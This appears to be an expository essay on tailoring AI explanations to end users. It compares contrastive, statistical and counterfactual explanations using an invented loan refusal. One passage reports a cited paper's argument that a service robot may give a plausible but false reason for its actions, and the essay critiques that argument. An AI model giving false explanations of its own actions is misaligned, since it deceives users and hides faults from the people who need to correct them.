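# Contrastive and Statistical Explanations for End Users: Matching the Form of an Explanation to What the User Believes and Wants to Know

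## The two forms of explanation and a worked case

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of its methods suit the engineers who build and repair these systems. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often fail everyone else. End users are people who use an AI output, or are affected by it, but did not build the system. Both a loan applicant and the bank clerk who handles the application are end users. Each usually wants an answer about one output.

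The form of an explanation is the kind of answer it gives, as distinct from its wording or its layout on a screen. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by citing what makes the difference between the two. A statistical explanation accounts for an output with numerical evidence of how often the output, or a factor behind it, occurs under stated conditions. A doctor who has prescribed drug B might give the patient a contrastive explanation, that drug A would not have been strong enough, or a statistical one, that most patients like this one recover on drug B.

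*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) catalogues nine kinds of explanation from the research literature in a form that software can read, and gives each a definition and a sample question. The contrastive question is "Why choose option A over option B that I typically choose?" The user is used to option B and expected it again. The statistical question is "What percentage of people with this condition have recovered?", and the answer consists of "numerical evidence on the likelihood of factors or processes influencing the result". The words "with this condition" fix the reference class, the group of cases from which the statistic comes, and the percentage depends on that group. The base rate is how common recovery is before anyone considers the particular case.

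Chari (2024) later extended the catalogue to fifteen kinds of explanation in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, keeping both definitions. *MetaExplainer* (2025) describes software that uses the catalogue to pick a kind of explanation for a user's question.

In a contrastive question, the output that occurred is the fact and the alternative is the foil. Miller (2017) takes these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton in his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. (Chari and colleagues instead use "foil" for the facts that would have led to the alternative.) People often leave the foil unspoken. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door shut. It is a poor answer for someone who wonders why she didn't turn on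 the air conditioning instead, since the heat would explain either action. Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanations* that separate answers to "why P" (the fact) and "why not Q" (the foil) leave people unsatisfied, because they expect to see the difference between the two.

### A refused loan

Ana is an invented applicant to an invented lender. She has an income of 30 and debts of 12, both in thousands, and one missed payment on her record. The lender's model computes

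score = −1 + 0.10 × income − 0.15 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments

and approves the loan if the score is 0 or above.

| Term | Ana's value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Income | 30 | 0.10 | +3.0 |
| Debt | 12 | −0.15 | −1.8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.6** |

Ana's score of −0.6 is below the cutoff of 0, so the lender refuses her. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability of repayment, which for Ana is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, so the lender approves applicants with at least that estimated probability.

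Ana asks, "Why was I refused?" A contrastive answer takes approval as the foil: "The missed payment made the difference. With your income and debts but no missed payment, your score would have been 0.2, and we would have approved the loan." A statistical answer might be: "Of every 100 applicants with a score like yours, about 35 repay. We approve when that number is 50 or more." The second answer is true only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 35% of the applicants it gives a 35% chance of repaying do repay.

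The two answers are useful for different things. With the first, Ana can check her record and contest the refusal if the payment arrived on time, but she learns nothing about how risky the loan is. From the second, she learns that roughly two in three borrowers with her score fail to repay. That should matter to her if she is about to take the same loan elsewhere at a higher rate, though it gives her no particular item to check or correct. Philosophers dispute whether a frequency alone explains a decision at all, but an applicant may still have good reason to want it.

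Real applicants in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation in cases like this. A mobile telephone operator in Austria turned a customer away after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the court did not think handing over the algorithm was enough. The court thought it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Ana's contrastive answer includes such a statement.

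### Neighbouring forms

Several other forms of explanation are easy to mistake for these two. Feature attribution is a list of how much each input contributed to the output. For Ana's model, the list is the last column of the table. For models too complicated to read directly, methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate the list. From this column, Ana would conclude that her debts counted most against her, but she would have to do the sum herself to see that the missed payment alone was enough to change the result. The problem is worse with text, where the list usually consists of highlighted words. Naveed and colleagues studied software that detects fake product reviews, and they argue that highlighting does little to help lay readers there. Because fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary, they say, the highlighted words tend to reflect correlations in the training data and few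 of the cues people use to judge a review.

A trace is a record of the steps the system took to reach its output. Ana's would read: start at −1, add 3.0, subtract 1.8, subtract 0.8, compare the result with 0, refuse. This is manageable with three inputs, but Miller does not count a displayed chain of causes as an explanation, because the reader still has to find the explanation in it.

A case-based explanation cites an earlier case that resembles the present one. The lender could tell Ana that it recently refused an applicant with an income of 29, debts of 12 and one missed payment. Like a statistical explanation, this refers to other people's cases, but a single precedent doesn't show how often such applicants are refused.

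A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have to differ for the output to differ. It is the form closest to the contrastive explanation, and authors often confuse the two. At least three counterfactuals are true of Ana: the model would have approved her with no missed payment, or with debts of 8 instead of 12, or with an income of 36 instead of 30. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "contrastive explanation" for a case similar to the one at hand but with a different predicted outcome, which most other authors call a counterfactual. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) explicitly warns that the terms are not synonyms.

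Miller distinguishes counterfactuals from foils. A counterfactual, in the sense that matters for causation, supposes that a cause had been absent, while a foil is a different outcome. The distinction matters when the foil changes. Suppose the lender had approved Ana last year, when she had the same income and debts but had not yet missed a payment, and she wants to know why it refused her this time. The missed payment explains the different decision. "With an income of 36 you would have got the loan" is still true, but it doesn't explain the different decision, because her income was 30 both times. A contrastive explanation often uses a counterfactual to show that the factor it cites makes a difference, as the lender's answer to Ana did, but the right counterfactual to use depends on the foil.

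An explanation of any form is faithful to the extent that it states what actually produced the output. "We refuse anyone who has missed a payment" would be short and clear but false, because an applicant with Ana's debts, her missed payment and an income of 40 scores 0.4 and gets the loan.

### What the user brings

A mental model is what the user believes about how the system, or its subject matter, works, and the user's expectations come from it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as an internal representation that people build through interaction and that their prior knowledge shapes. They give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and who may therefore unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. They also criticize researchers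 for using the term loosely, swapping it with "folk theory" or "sensemaking", and for measuring mental models by anything from interviews to drawings to prediction tests. Two studies of "mental models" may therefore be about different things.

Intent is what the user wants the explanation for. In *Tell me more*, Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024) distinguish five intents: to understand how the system reaches decisions, learn how well it performs, find out what action to take, check that it complies with rules such as fairness, and find its defects. Ana could have any of these intents, and for most of them "Why was I refused?" would be a natural first question.

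The remaining terms describe how an explanation affects the user. Belief is how probable the user thinks a particular output or claim is. The standard measure of how far a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over its rival is the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis and its probability under the second. A missed payment favours "Ana will default" over "Ana will repay" to the extent that defaulters miss payments more often than repayers do. Trust is the user's attitude that the system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they note that people may have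 to rely on a system they do not trust much.

Belief, trust and reliance do not always change together. Suppose a loan officer reads that Ana's missed payment made the difference and finds it in the bank's records. Her belief that the refusal is right rises from 60% to 80%. While she has the records open, she notices that the system misread two other applicants' incomes last week, and her trust in it falls. Her reliance on the system does not change. She confirms the refusal, as she would have done anyway, because overriding the system requires a manager's signature. An experimenter would have reported a success after measuring only her belief, a failure after measuring only her trust, and no effect after measuring only her reliance.

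Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found something similar outside the invented bank when they interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* The students said they trusted human teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish, and used AI answers heavily despite distrusting them. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one explained. The sample is very small, and what the students said they did may differ from what they do, but the interviews are enough to show that people's reliance on a source does not always match their trust in it.

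The choice of form therefore seems to depend on the user at least as much as on the model. If Ana thinks that the lender looks only at income, she is wrong about what decided her case, and a contrast will correct her. If she knows about the missed payment but is sure that nearly everyone in her position repays, another contrast will leave her error in place, while a frequency will address it directly. Several authors have made similar proposals. Chari defines an explanation as an account "sensitive to the end-user's understanding, context, and current needs", and in a credit-approval example she assigns contrastive explanations to customers and earlier cases to loan officers. That assignment was a design choice, not the result of a trial. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents modelled on beliefs, desires and intentions, advises that the foil should match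 what the user expected, which a designer can ensure by letting the user name it.

Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, had a language model write explanations in those terms, and asked 166 participants to rate them against highlighted words. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust. But they differed from the highlights both in matching how people think and in being prose, so these advantages can't be attributed to the match alone.

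The claim to be tested is that the form of an explanation should follow what the user believes and wants to know. It would be wrong if one form served nearly everyone well whatever they already believed, or if matched explanations only made people more likely to accept outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. In either case, a lender would have little reason to ask Ana what she believes or wants to know before answering her.

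## Finding out what the user asks and expects, and choosing a form

To match an explanation to Ana, the lender first has to find out what she is asking, what she already believes about the decision and what she plans to do with the answer.

### Collecting questions

In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied applications that react to a user's surroundings or activity. They described scenarios to people online, collected the questions participants wanted to ask, and sorted the questions into types. The types included why the application did something, why it didn't do something else, how it works in general, what it would do if circumstances changed, and how certain it is.

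Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, adapted these types into a question bank for machine learning. They listed the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce, then worked out which questions each kind could answer. This gave them two new types of question: what is the smallest change that would produce a different prediction ("how to be that"), and how much could change while the prediction stayed the same ("how to still be this"). They also included questions about the training data, the output and the system's accuracy, for a total of nine categories.

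They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about the AI products they worked on. Each listed the questions that users of the product ask before going through the question bank on a set of cards. The interviews yielded 170 questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product. The remaining 24 gave them five more forms of question, including how the system will change over time and what experience other people have had with it.

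"Why" questions ranked near the top and came up for every product, usually after an output that surprised someone. The designers were unhappy with the tools for answering them. One, who worked on an inventory system, complained that LIME would attribute a garment's poor expected sales to its boot cut without telling her whether a skinny cut would have done better. The skinny cut is her foil, which a list of feature weights can't include. Liao and colleagues point out that the model usually has no record of what the user expected instead, so someone has to ask the user.

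Accuracy ranked near the bottom. Designers doubted that lay users could do much with the figures, and one called a 67% confidence score "a stupid and hard to use metric". "What if" and "how to be that" questions also ranked low, and the designers recalled users asking only three of them. But few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. A collection of past questions therefore tends to undercount questions that call for new kinds of explanation.

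The bank grew out of algorithms for explaining models, so nearly all its questions are about the model. It also has no separate category for questions about patients, such as "What percentage of people with this condition recover?" The nearest is the late addition about other people's experience. A designer who relied on the bank alone could easily conclude that users don't want statistical explanations.

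The 20 informants were also designers at a single company reporting what users had asked them. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the question bank with users directly in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*. Twelve art historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they used an image-retrieval system to search museum collections for a task from their own research. No one prompted them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then tried to match each relevant remark to one of the bank's 49 questions.

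The researchers added 11 questions. Some were about the interface, such as what a button does. Others were about which museum a picture came from, whether the system learns from the user's own searches, and who made it, which the historians asked often. The researchers also spent a lot of time trying to tell existing questions apart, because the same remark often fitted both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" An unfamiliar search tool will prompt more questions about buttons than a letter refusing a loan, so the 11 additions may not suit other systems, though "Who is responsible for this?" probably applies to Ana's case too.

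*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), a follow-up by Liao and others, collects questions directly from users. For each question, the interviewer also asks why the user would ask it and "What would a good answer to this question look like?" The paper's example is a system for predicting adverse events in healthcare, for which the team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses.

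The first prompt often shows what the user wants the answer for. One of the IBM designers described supply-chain managers who ask why the system expects a shipment to be late because they want a cause they can act on. They can do nothing about the weather, but a phone call may fix a small problem. Ana's reason might be "because you approved me last year", which supplies the foil. If it is instead "because another lender has offered me the money and I'm wondering whether to take it", she needs to know how often borrowers like her repay.

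People who are happy with an output may have few questions. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists the information that users draw on when they act on an AI system's output. Some participants wanted to know how changing an input, such as a student's test scores, would change the result. One said that the assumptions of the system's creators did not matter as long as the output was favourable. A lender that interviewed only approved applicants would probably learn little about what refused applicants need.

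### Eliciting the mental model

A question shows what someone wants to know, but it may not reveal what they wrongly take for granted. Naveed and colleagues built their fake-review explanations with a method called MIND-X, which makes the user's mental model a separate object of study. It has six steps:

1. Define the system that makes the decisions.
2. Find out how users reason about the same task.
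3. Have a language model account for each decision in the users' own concepts.
4. Decide what the explanations should achieve.
5. Have a language model adapt the account to those goals, the audience and the setting.
6. Test the result on people.

For the first step, they had ChatGPT 5.0 classify each review as real or fake and explain its verdict in the same response, instead of training their own detector.

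For the second, they interviewed ten people by video. The participants judged a mix of genuine and fake reviews while thinking aloud, and two researchers coded the transcripts. Participants tended to see reviews as genuine if they were short and plainly worded, or if they mentioned both strengths and faults. Long, detailed reviews, repeated urging to buy, contradictions and studio-quality photographs made them suspicious. The cues sometimes conflicted. One person took a repeated word as a sign of real excitement but distrusted reviews that were too positive. All ten participants had university degrees, and three worked or studied in human-computer interaction, so other shoppers may use different cues.

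The third step turned these cues into a template. For each verdict, the language model had to name a cue, state how a reader would perceive it and explain how it affected the verdict. One review described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, and the explanation gave this contradiction as a reason to think the review was fake. The goals in the fourth step were understandability, satisfaction, trust, low mental effort, help with decisions and persuasiveness. In the fifth step, a second prompt, which included the account from the third step but not the review, was used to turn that account into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper in a hurry.

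The test compared these written explanations with coloured highlighting of words in the review. Each of the 166 participants saw six reviews with both explanations side by side and rated their preference from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). Cohen's d is the average preference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

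| What participants compared | Average preference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Participants clearly preferred the written explanations. The analysis treats the 996 ratings as independent, although each person supplied six, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Even if each participant counted only once, the weakest of these effects would be far too large to attribute to chance. However, the six results in the table may not be separate findings. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which one favourable impression influences every answer. Only mental effort was somewhat distinct from the other measures.

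It is hard to credit the match with users' mental models because the two kinds of explanation also differed in form and came from different classifiers. ChatGPT produced the prose, while the highlighting came from an older detector and a method that traces its prediction back to individual words. A third group of explanations, written by ChatGPT at the same length but without the cues from the interviews, would have helped. Naveed and colleagues say that fluent language can still miss what users care about, but they did not include that comparison. They defend their baseline as a deliberate choice for this task. That choice is reasonable for a shop deciding between these two displays, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether the ten interviews were worth doing.

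The outcomes were comparative ratings, so someone who trusted neither explanation could still report that the prose increased their trust more. Because ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, participants never saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict. Greater persuasiveness counted as a success throughout the test, but with a wrong verdict it would encourage over-reliance.

Naveed and colleagues use the mental models they elicit as a vocabulary for explanations, which cite the cues that users already rely on. Some of those cues are wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews are long and polished, and gave up the belief after seeing how the system classified some of them. An explanation that cited polish as grounds for suspicion would have fit this person's mental model and confirmed the mistake. The prompt is especially likely to produce such explanations because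 it is designed to mirror users' reasoning, not to reproduce the classifier's. Naveed and colleagues recognize the danger and propose that a good explanation should fit both the classifier's procedure and the evidence in the world, but their test measured neither.

The lender could use what it learns to look for errors in Ana's understanding. It might ask her what it would decide for someone with her debts and missed payment but an income of 40. If she wrongly answers "refuse", she probably thinks that a missed payment rules everyone out. It might then ask how many of every 100 applicants with her score repay, and compare her answer with the correct figure, 35. Both questions take about a minute, and her answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike a satisfaction rating.

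### From the question to the form

Chari and colleagues list sufficiency conditions for each kind of explanation in their catalogue. A contrastive explanation requires one recommendation that the system made and another that it made or could have made. It also requires the facts that led to the first and those that would have led to the second, and the two must be comparable. A statistical explanation requires numerical evidence about how often the outcome in the recommendation occurs.

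These conditions depend on what the system has available, so they can rule out a form but can't show that the user needs it. The lender can meet the contrastive condition with its scoring formula alone. To meet the statistical condition, it needs repayment records, and a lender that has always refused applicants with Ana's score will have none for them.

To test the catalogue, Chari and colleagues wrote five "competency questions" that a system designer should be able to answer by consulting it. In the fourth, a system has compared several medications and ranked them using abductive reasoning (inference from observations to the hypothesis that best accounts for them). The catalogue returns a contrastive explanation, which fits because a ranking always has a runner-up that can serve as the foil. In the fifth, a user wants numerical evidence about patients on a drug. The catalogue returns a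 statistical explanation, to be produced by clustering, which groups similar cases, and then generalizing from the groups. This is not a hard test, since the question already asks for "numerical evidence". Chari and colleagues also wrote both the questions and the answers, so the exercise shows that a designer can look up a rule but doesn't show that the rule suits users.

Their clinical case shows how a system would apply such a rule. They held a panel with three diabetes specialists, designed a prototype around the needs the specialists described, and watched clinicians use it to work through a complex patient case. One question from these sessions was "Why Drug B over Drug A?" The system finds high blood sugar in the patient's record and deduces that Drug A is not sufficient. It then finds in the treatment guidelines that Drug B is the preferred drug. It uses these reasons against Drug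 A and for Drug B to fill the slots of a contrastive explanation.

The summary attached to the example is "Guidelines recommend Drug B for this patient". A clinician who expected Drug A would learn little from it, because it leaves out the patient's blood sugar, the reason A is unsuitable. Adding the blood sugar would still give the clinician one reason against A and a separate reason for B, which Mahmood and colleagues say leaves people unsatisfied. A proper contrast would compare the drugs on the same point, by saying that A would not lower this patient's blood sugar enough and B would. The example contains no fact about how far B lowers blood sugar, so the system could meet all the formal conditions and still be unable to give this contrast.

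More than half the time, the clinicians needed either everyday explanations, which drew on their own clinical experience, or contextual ones, which drew on circumstances beyond the explicit inputs. The other seven kinds in the catalogue made up the rest, and the clinicians did not often want either of the two main forms.

The table below lists a form of explanation to try first for some common questions. The pairings follow from the definitions of the forms and from the studies of users' questions, but designers should still test them with the intended users.

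| The user asks | Form to try first | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?", after a surprise | Contrastive, with the expected output as the foil | "We approved you last year. Since then you have missed a payment." |
| "What can I change?" | Counterfactual, using only inputs the user can change | "With debts of 8 instead of 12, you would get the loan." |
| "How often does this go well?" | Statistical, with the reference class stated | "Of every 100 applicants with a score like yours, about 35 repay." |
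| "Should I believe it?" | Statistical, about the system's past accuracy, plus the evidence for and against this output | How many past applicants with a 35% estimate did repay, and what speaks for and against the estimate in her case |
| "Who is responsible?" or "Will you keep my data?" | Neither | A name, or the data policy |

The fourth row is the least certain. The IBM designers thought that accuracy figures would put lay users off, but also that users wanted to know whether a system was good enough for a particular purpose. A figure based on cases like the user's own comes closer to meeting that need than an overall accuracy score does.

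An explanation whose form doesn't fit the user's question can do more harm than leaving the question unanswered. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time, and for each had to say which three features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. One explanation was a counterfactual, which can be used to answer only the last question. All nine answered that question correctly, but seven also took the features in the smallest set of changes to be the most important ones, and four inferred from the direction of a change whether the feature had helped or hurt.

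Ana could make both mistakes. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she may conclude that the missed payment counted most against her. It took 0.8 off her score, while her debts took off 1.8. If the lender tells her that an income of 36 would have been enough, she may conclude that her income of 30 counted against her, although it added 3.0. Both statements are true, but Ana may well want to know how much each factor counted for or against her, and they could mislead her about that.

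Showing every form at once did not solve the problem. When Xuan and colleagues showed all three explanations on one screen, participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One participant wrongly ranked the features by the shape of some curves, then saw what seemed to be the same ranking in the chart of feature contributions and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Nine interviews are too few to estimate how common these errors are, but the errors are a good reason to choose a form for each question. Software can also make this choice during a conversation, by checking whether the current explanation can answer each new question.

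### When the builder and the user want different things

The people who pay for an explanation may have a purpose other than serving the user. Liao and colleagues found that product teams mostly worry about users trusting a system too little, and want explanations to increase its adoption. Teams also have reasons not to explain at all. They want to protect proprietary data and avoid legal or marketing trouble, and one designer worried about a product becoming a "victim of trying to be too transparent".

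*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) defends putting acceptance first in some cases. When someone asks a service robot about a surprising action, such as taking the long way around a building, the paper argues that it may be better for the robot to give a reason the user is likely to understand or accept than the true one, provided the reason is plausible enough wherever people are likely to observe the robot. This may matter little for one detour, but the paper also says that the explanation should help the user understand the robot and use it better, and a false reason makes both harder. If the robot blames a colleague's instructions when a sensor is failing, the user will speak to the colleague and leave the sensor unrepaired.

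A lender can serve itself at Ana's expense without saying anything false. If it wants fewer appeals, it can tell her that an income of 36 would have been enough, which is true and hard for her to dispute. It could instead tell her that the missed payment made the difference, which is also true but gives her something to check. Both explanations are faithful to the model, so both would pass a check for faithfulness, but the lender's choice between them determines whether Ana finds out about an error in her record.

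European law gives some protection against this. In the Austrian telephone case (C-203/22), the Court of Justice required an explanation that lets the person challenge the decision, and the statement about income does little to help with that. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear account of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk uses with legal or similarly significant effects, and the Act lists creditworthiness assessments among them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right starts on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Neither the judgment nor the article requires a particular form of explanation.

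AI developers have written rules about persuasion for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to influence people in ways that bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis.

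Selective emphasis is hard to forbid in contrastive explanations, because they work by picking out one difference and leaving out the rest. The selection is easier to defend when the user's question determines it. If Ana says she expected the same answer as last year, the lender can no longer cite her income, because it hasn't changed since then. If she doesn't name a foil, the lender can ask her for one before drafting the answer.

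## Building a contrastive explanation

The lender can build a contrastive answer for Ana in five steps: state the fact, identify the foil, find what differs between them, drop what they share, and check the result against the model. Most of this is arithmetic, since the scoring formula has only three inputs. Identifying the foil is the hard part because the formula doesn't show what Ana is comparing her refusal with.

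### What a "why" question leaves unsaid

The fact should be only the model's output, for example that the model refused this application, with these inputs, on this date. "You are a bad risk" is an interpretation, which the lender would have to defend separately.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the standard account of the foil in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that a why-question has a topic (the fact), a contrast class (the fact and its alternatives) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer. The same words can go with different contrast classes. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it and didn't throw it away. Ana's question is ambiguous in the same way. "Why did you refuse *me*?" compares her with other applicants, "Why did you *refuse* me?"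 compares refusal with approval, and "Why did you refuse me *now*?" compares this year with last year. Stress usually shows which comparison is meant in speech, but it is lost if she types the question into a form.

Van Fraassen also held that a why-question assumes, among other things, that something favoured the fact over the alternatives. When that assumption is false, the right response is to correct the question. Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than offering half the amount. The lender should tell her that its model only approves or refuses the amount on the form, so nothing in her application counted against a loan of half the size.

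Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) has the best-known example of an answer with the wrong foil. A priest visits the bank robber Willie Sutton in prison and asks why he robs banks. Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks instead of, say, grocers. Lenders can easily give the same kind of answer. "Because we only approve scores of 0 or more" is true, and it explains why a score of −0.6 leads to a refusal, but Ana probably wants to know why her score was −0.6.

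Psychologists reached a similar view of everyday explanation. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, quote Denis Hilton's 1990 version: "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it." Hilton treated explanation as a kind of conversation, in which people expect to hear what is relevant and no more than they need. This is a good reason to leave out whatever the fact and foil share, such as Ana's income when the foil is last year's approval.

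### From the foil to the difference

Peter Lipton proposed a test in 1990, the difference condition, for what belongs in the answer. He argued that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Philosophers often use the example of syphilis and paresis, a disease of the brain. Only a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so Jones's syphilis doesn't show that he was bound to get it. But if Smith never had syphilis, Jones's syphilis does explain why Jones rather than Smith has paresis. If Smith had syphilis too, Jones's syphilis doesn't explain the difference between them. A good contrastive answer can therefore cite a cause that was far from enough to produce the fact, as long as that cause was absent in the foil's case.

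The example compares two people who both exist. In a 2018 paper on contrastive explanation and causal models, Miller called this kind of question bi-factual, because both outcomes occurred, as in "Why does Jones have paresis but Smith doesn't?" He distinguished it from a counterfactual question, which is about a single case and an outcome that didn't occur in it, as when Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her.

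Bi-factual questions are easier to answer. Suppose Ana's neighbour also has an income of 30 and debts of 12, but no missed payments. His score is 0.2, and he got the loan. Subtracting Ana's contributions from his, line by line, gives 0 for income, 0 for debts and 0.8 for missed payments, so her missed payment accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

The answer changes with a different neighbour. Someone with an income of 40, debts of 12 and one missed payment scores 0.4. Ana also has one missed payment, so that factor cancels, and income accounts for the entire gap of 1.0 between their scores. A third neighbour has an income of 26, debts of 10 and no missed payments, and scores 0.1. Compared with Ana's, her score is 0.4 lower for income, 0.3 higher for debts and 0.8 higher for missed payments. A fair answer would mention that Ana has the higher income. It could leave out the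 debts, since debts of 10 would only have brought Ana to −0.3, while a clean record alone would have been enough.

The lender can't discuss a neighbour's finances with Ana, but it can use her own successful application from last year as the second case and find the differences in the same way.

A counterfactual question gives the lender less information. Ana's loan wasn't approved, so there is no history of an approval to compare with the history of her refusal. The lender has to imagine a version of Ana who got the loan, and there are many possible versions.

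### The nearest change that would have been enough

The usual solution is to look for the imagined case that is most like the real one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced this method to explainable AI in 2017. *ReasonX* gives their search as a formula, in which x is the real input, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the output the user wanted and d a measure of distance:

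minimize over x′, maximize over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes an altered input whose output is far from the target, and the second penalizes changes to the input. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to the target. For Ana, f could be the estimated probability of repayment and y′ the 50% she needs. When λ is small, leaving her application unchanged gives the lowest total. As λ grows, the solution moves towards the cutoff, and it stops there because going further would only increase the distance from her original application.

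With so simple a model, the lender can find the solutions by hand. Ana is 0.6 short of the cutoff.

- Each 1 off her debts adds 0.15, so she needs to cut them by 0.6 / 0.15 = 4, from 12 to 8.
- Each 1 on her income adds 0.10, so she needs to raise it by 0.6 / 0.10 = 6, from 30 to 36.
- With no missed payment she gains 0.8 at once and reaches 0.2.

She could also combine changes. Raising her income by 3 and cutting her debts by 2 would add 0.3 each, and there are endless combinations like it. The nearest solution depends on how the lender measures distance. Suppose its applicants have incomes from 10 to 110, debts from 0 to 40 and up to 4 missed payments, though most have missed none. Suppose also that the median absolute deviation (the median of the applicants' distances from the median) is 5 for both income and debts.

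| How to measure the change | No missed payment | Debts 12 → 8 | Income 30 → 36 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| Raw size of the change | 1 | 4 | 6 | No missed payment |
| Share of the applicants' range | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Income |
| Multiples of the median absolute deviation | Undefined | 0.8 | 1.2 | Debts |

Each measure that gives a result gives a different nearest change. Comparing raw sizes makes little sense, because it sets thousands against a count of payments, but the other measures are all reasonable. The undefined entry arises because most applicants have no missed payments, so the median absolute deviation for that input is 0, and the formula divides by it. A programmer has to substitute another number, and that number determines whether the missed payment can ever be the nearest change.

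The table adds up the changes to separate inputs. Straight-line distance, which squares each change before adding, favours small changes to several inputs. In raw units, with the missed payment unchanged, the nearest solution would be to raise Ana's income by 1.8 and cut her debts by 2.8. That is a distance of 3.3, compared with 4 for cutting her debts alone. This solves the equation, but most people would rather hear about one change than two changes of odd amounts.

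Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, note that existing methods differ in how they define closeness, but show that designing a method involves more than choosing a distance measure. They list nine properties one might want from a counterfactual explanation, prove that no method can have certain combinations of them, and find that the possible combinations produce five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing software produces only one type, which gives new values that would change this decision if everything else stayed the same.

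Debts of 8 would get Ana the loan if nothing else changed, but an applicant with debts of 8, one missed payment and an income of 20 scores −1.0. Ana herself would fail if her income fell to 29 while she was paying off the debt. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always find a set of new values that guarantees a different decision whatever the other inputs are. The lender should therefore tell Ana that its figure assumes nothing else changes.

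### Ties and impossible changes

Ana's three solutions tie on the simplest measure, the number of inputs changed. Another of Amgoud and Cooper's types of explanation, the necessary reason, can break the tie. A part of the input is a necessary reason if replacing it with anything else would change the decision. Ana's income doesn't qualify, because she would still have failed with an income of 31. Her debts don't qualify either, because debts of 11 would not have been low enough. Her missed payment qualifies if the lender records only whether an applicant has ever missed one, because the only other possible entry is then "no". If the lender counts missed payments, the entry could also be 2, and then nothing in her application qualifies. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method of this type fails to produce an explanation for some inputs.

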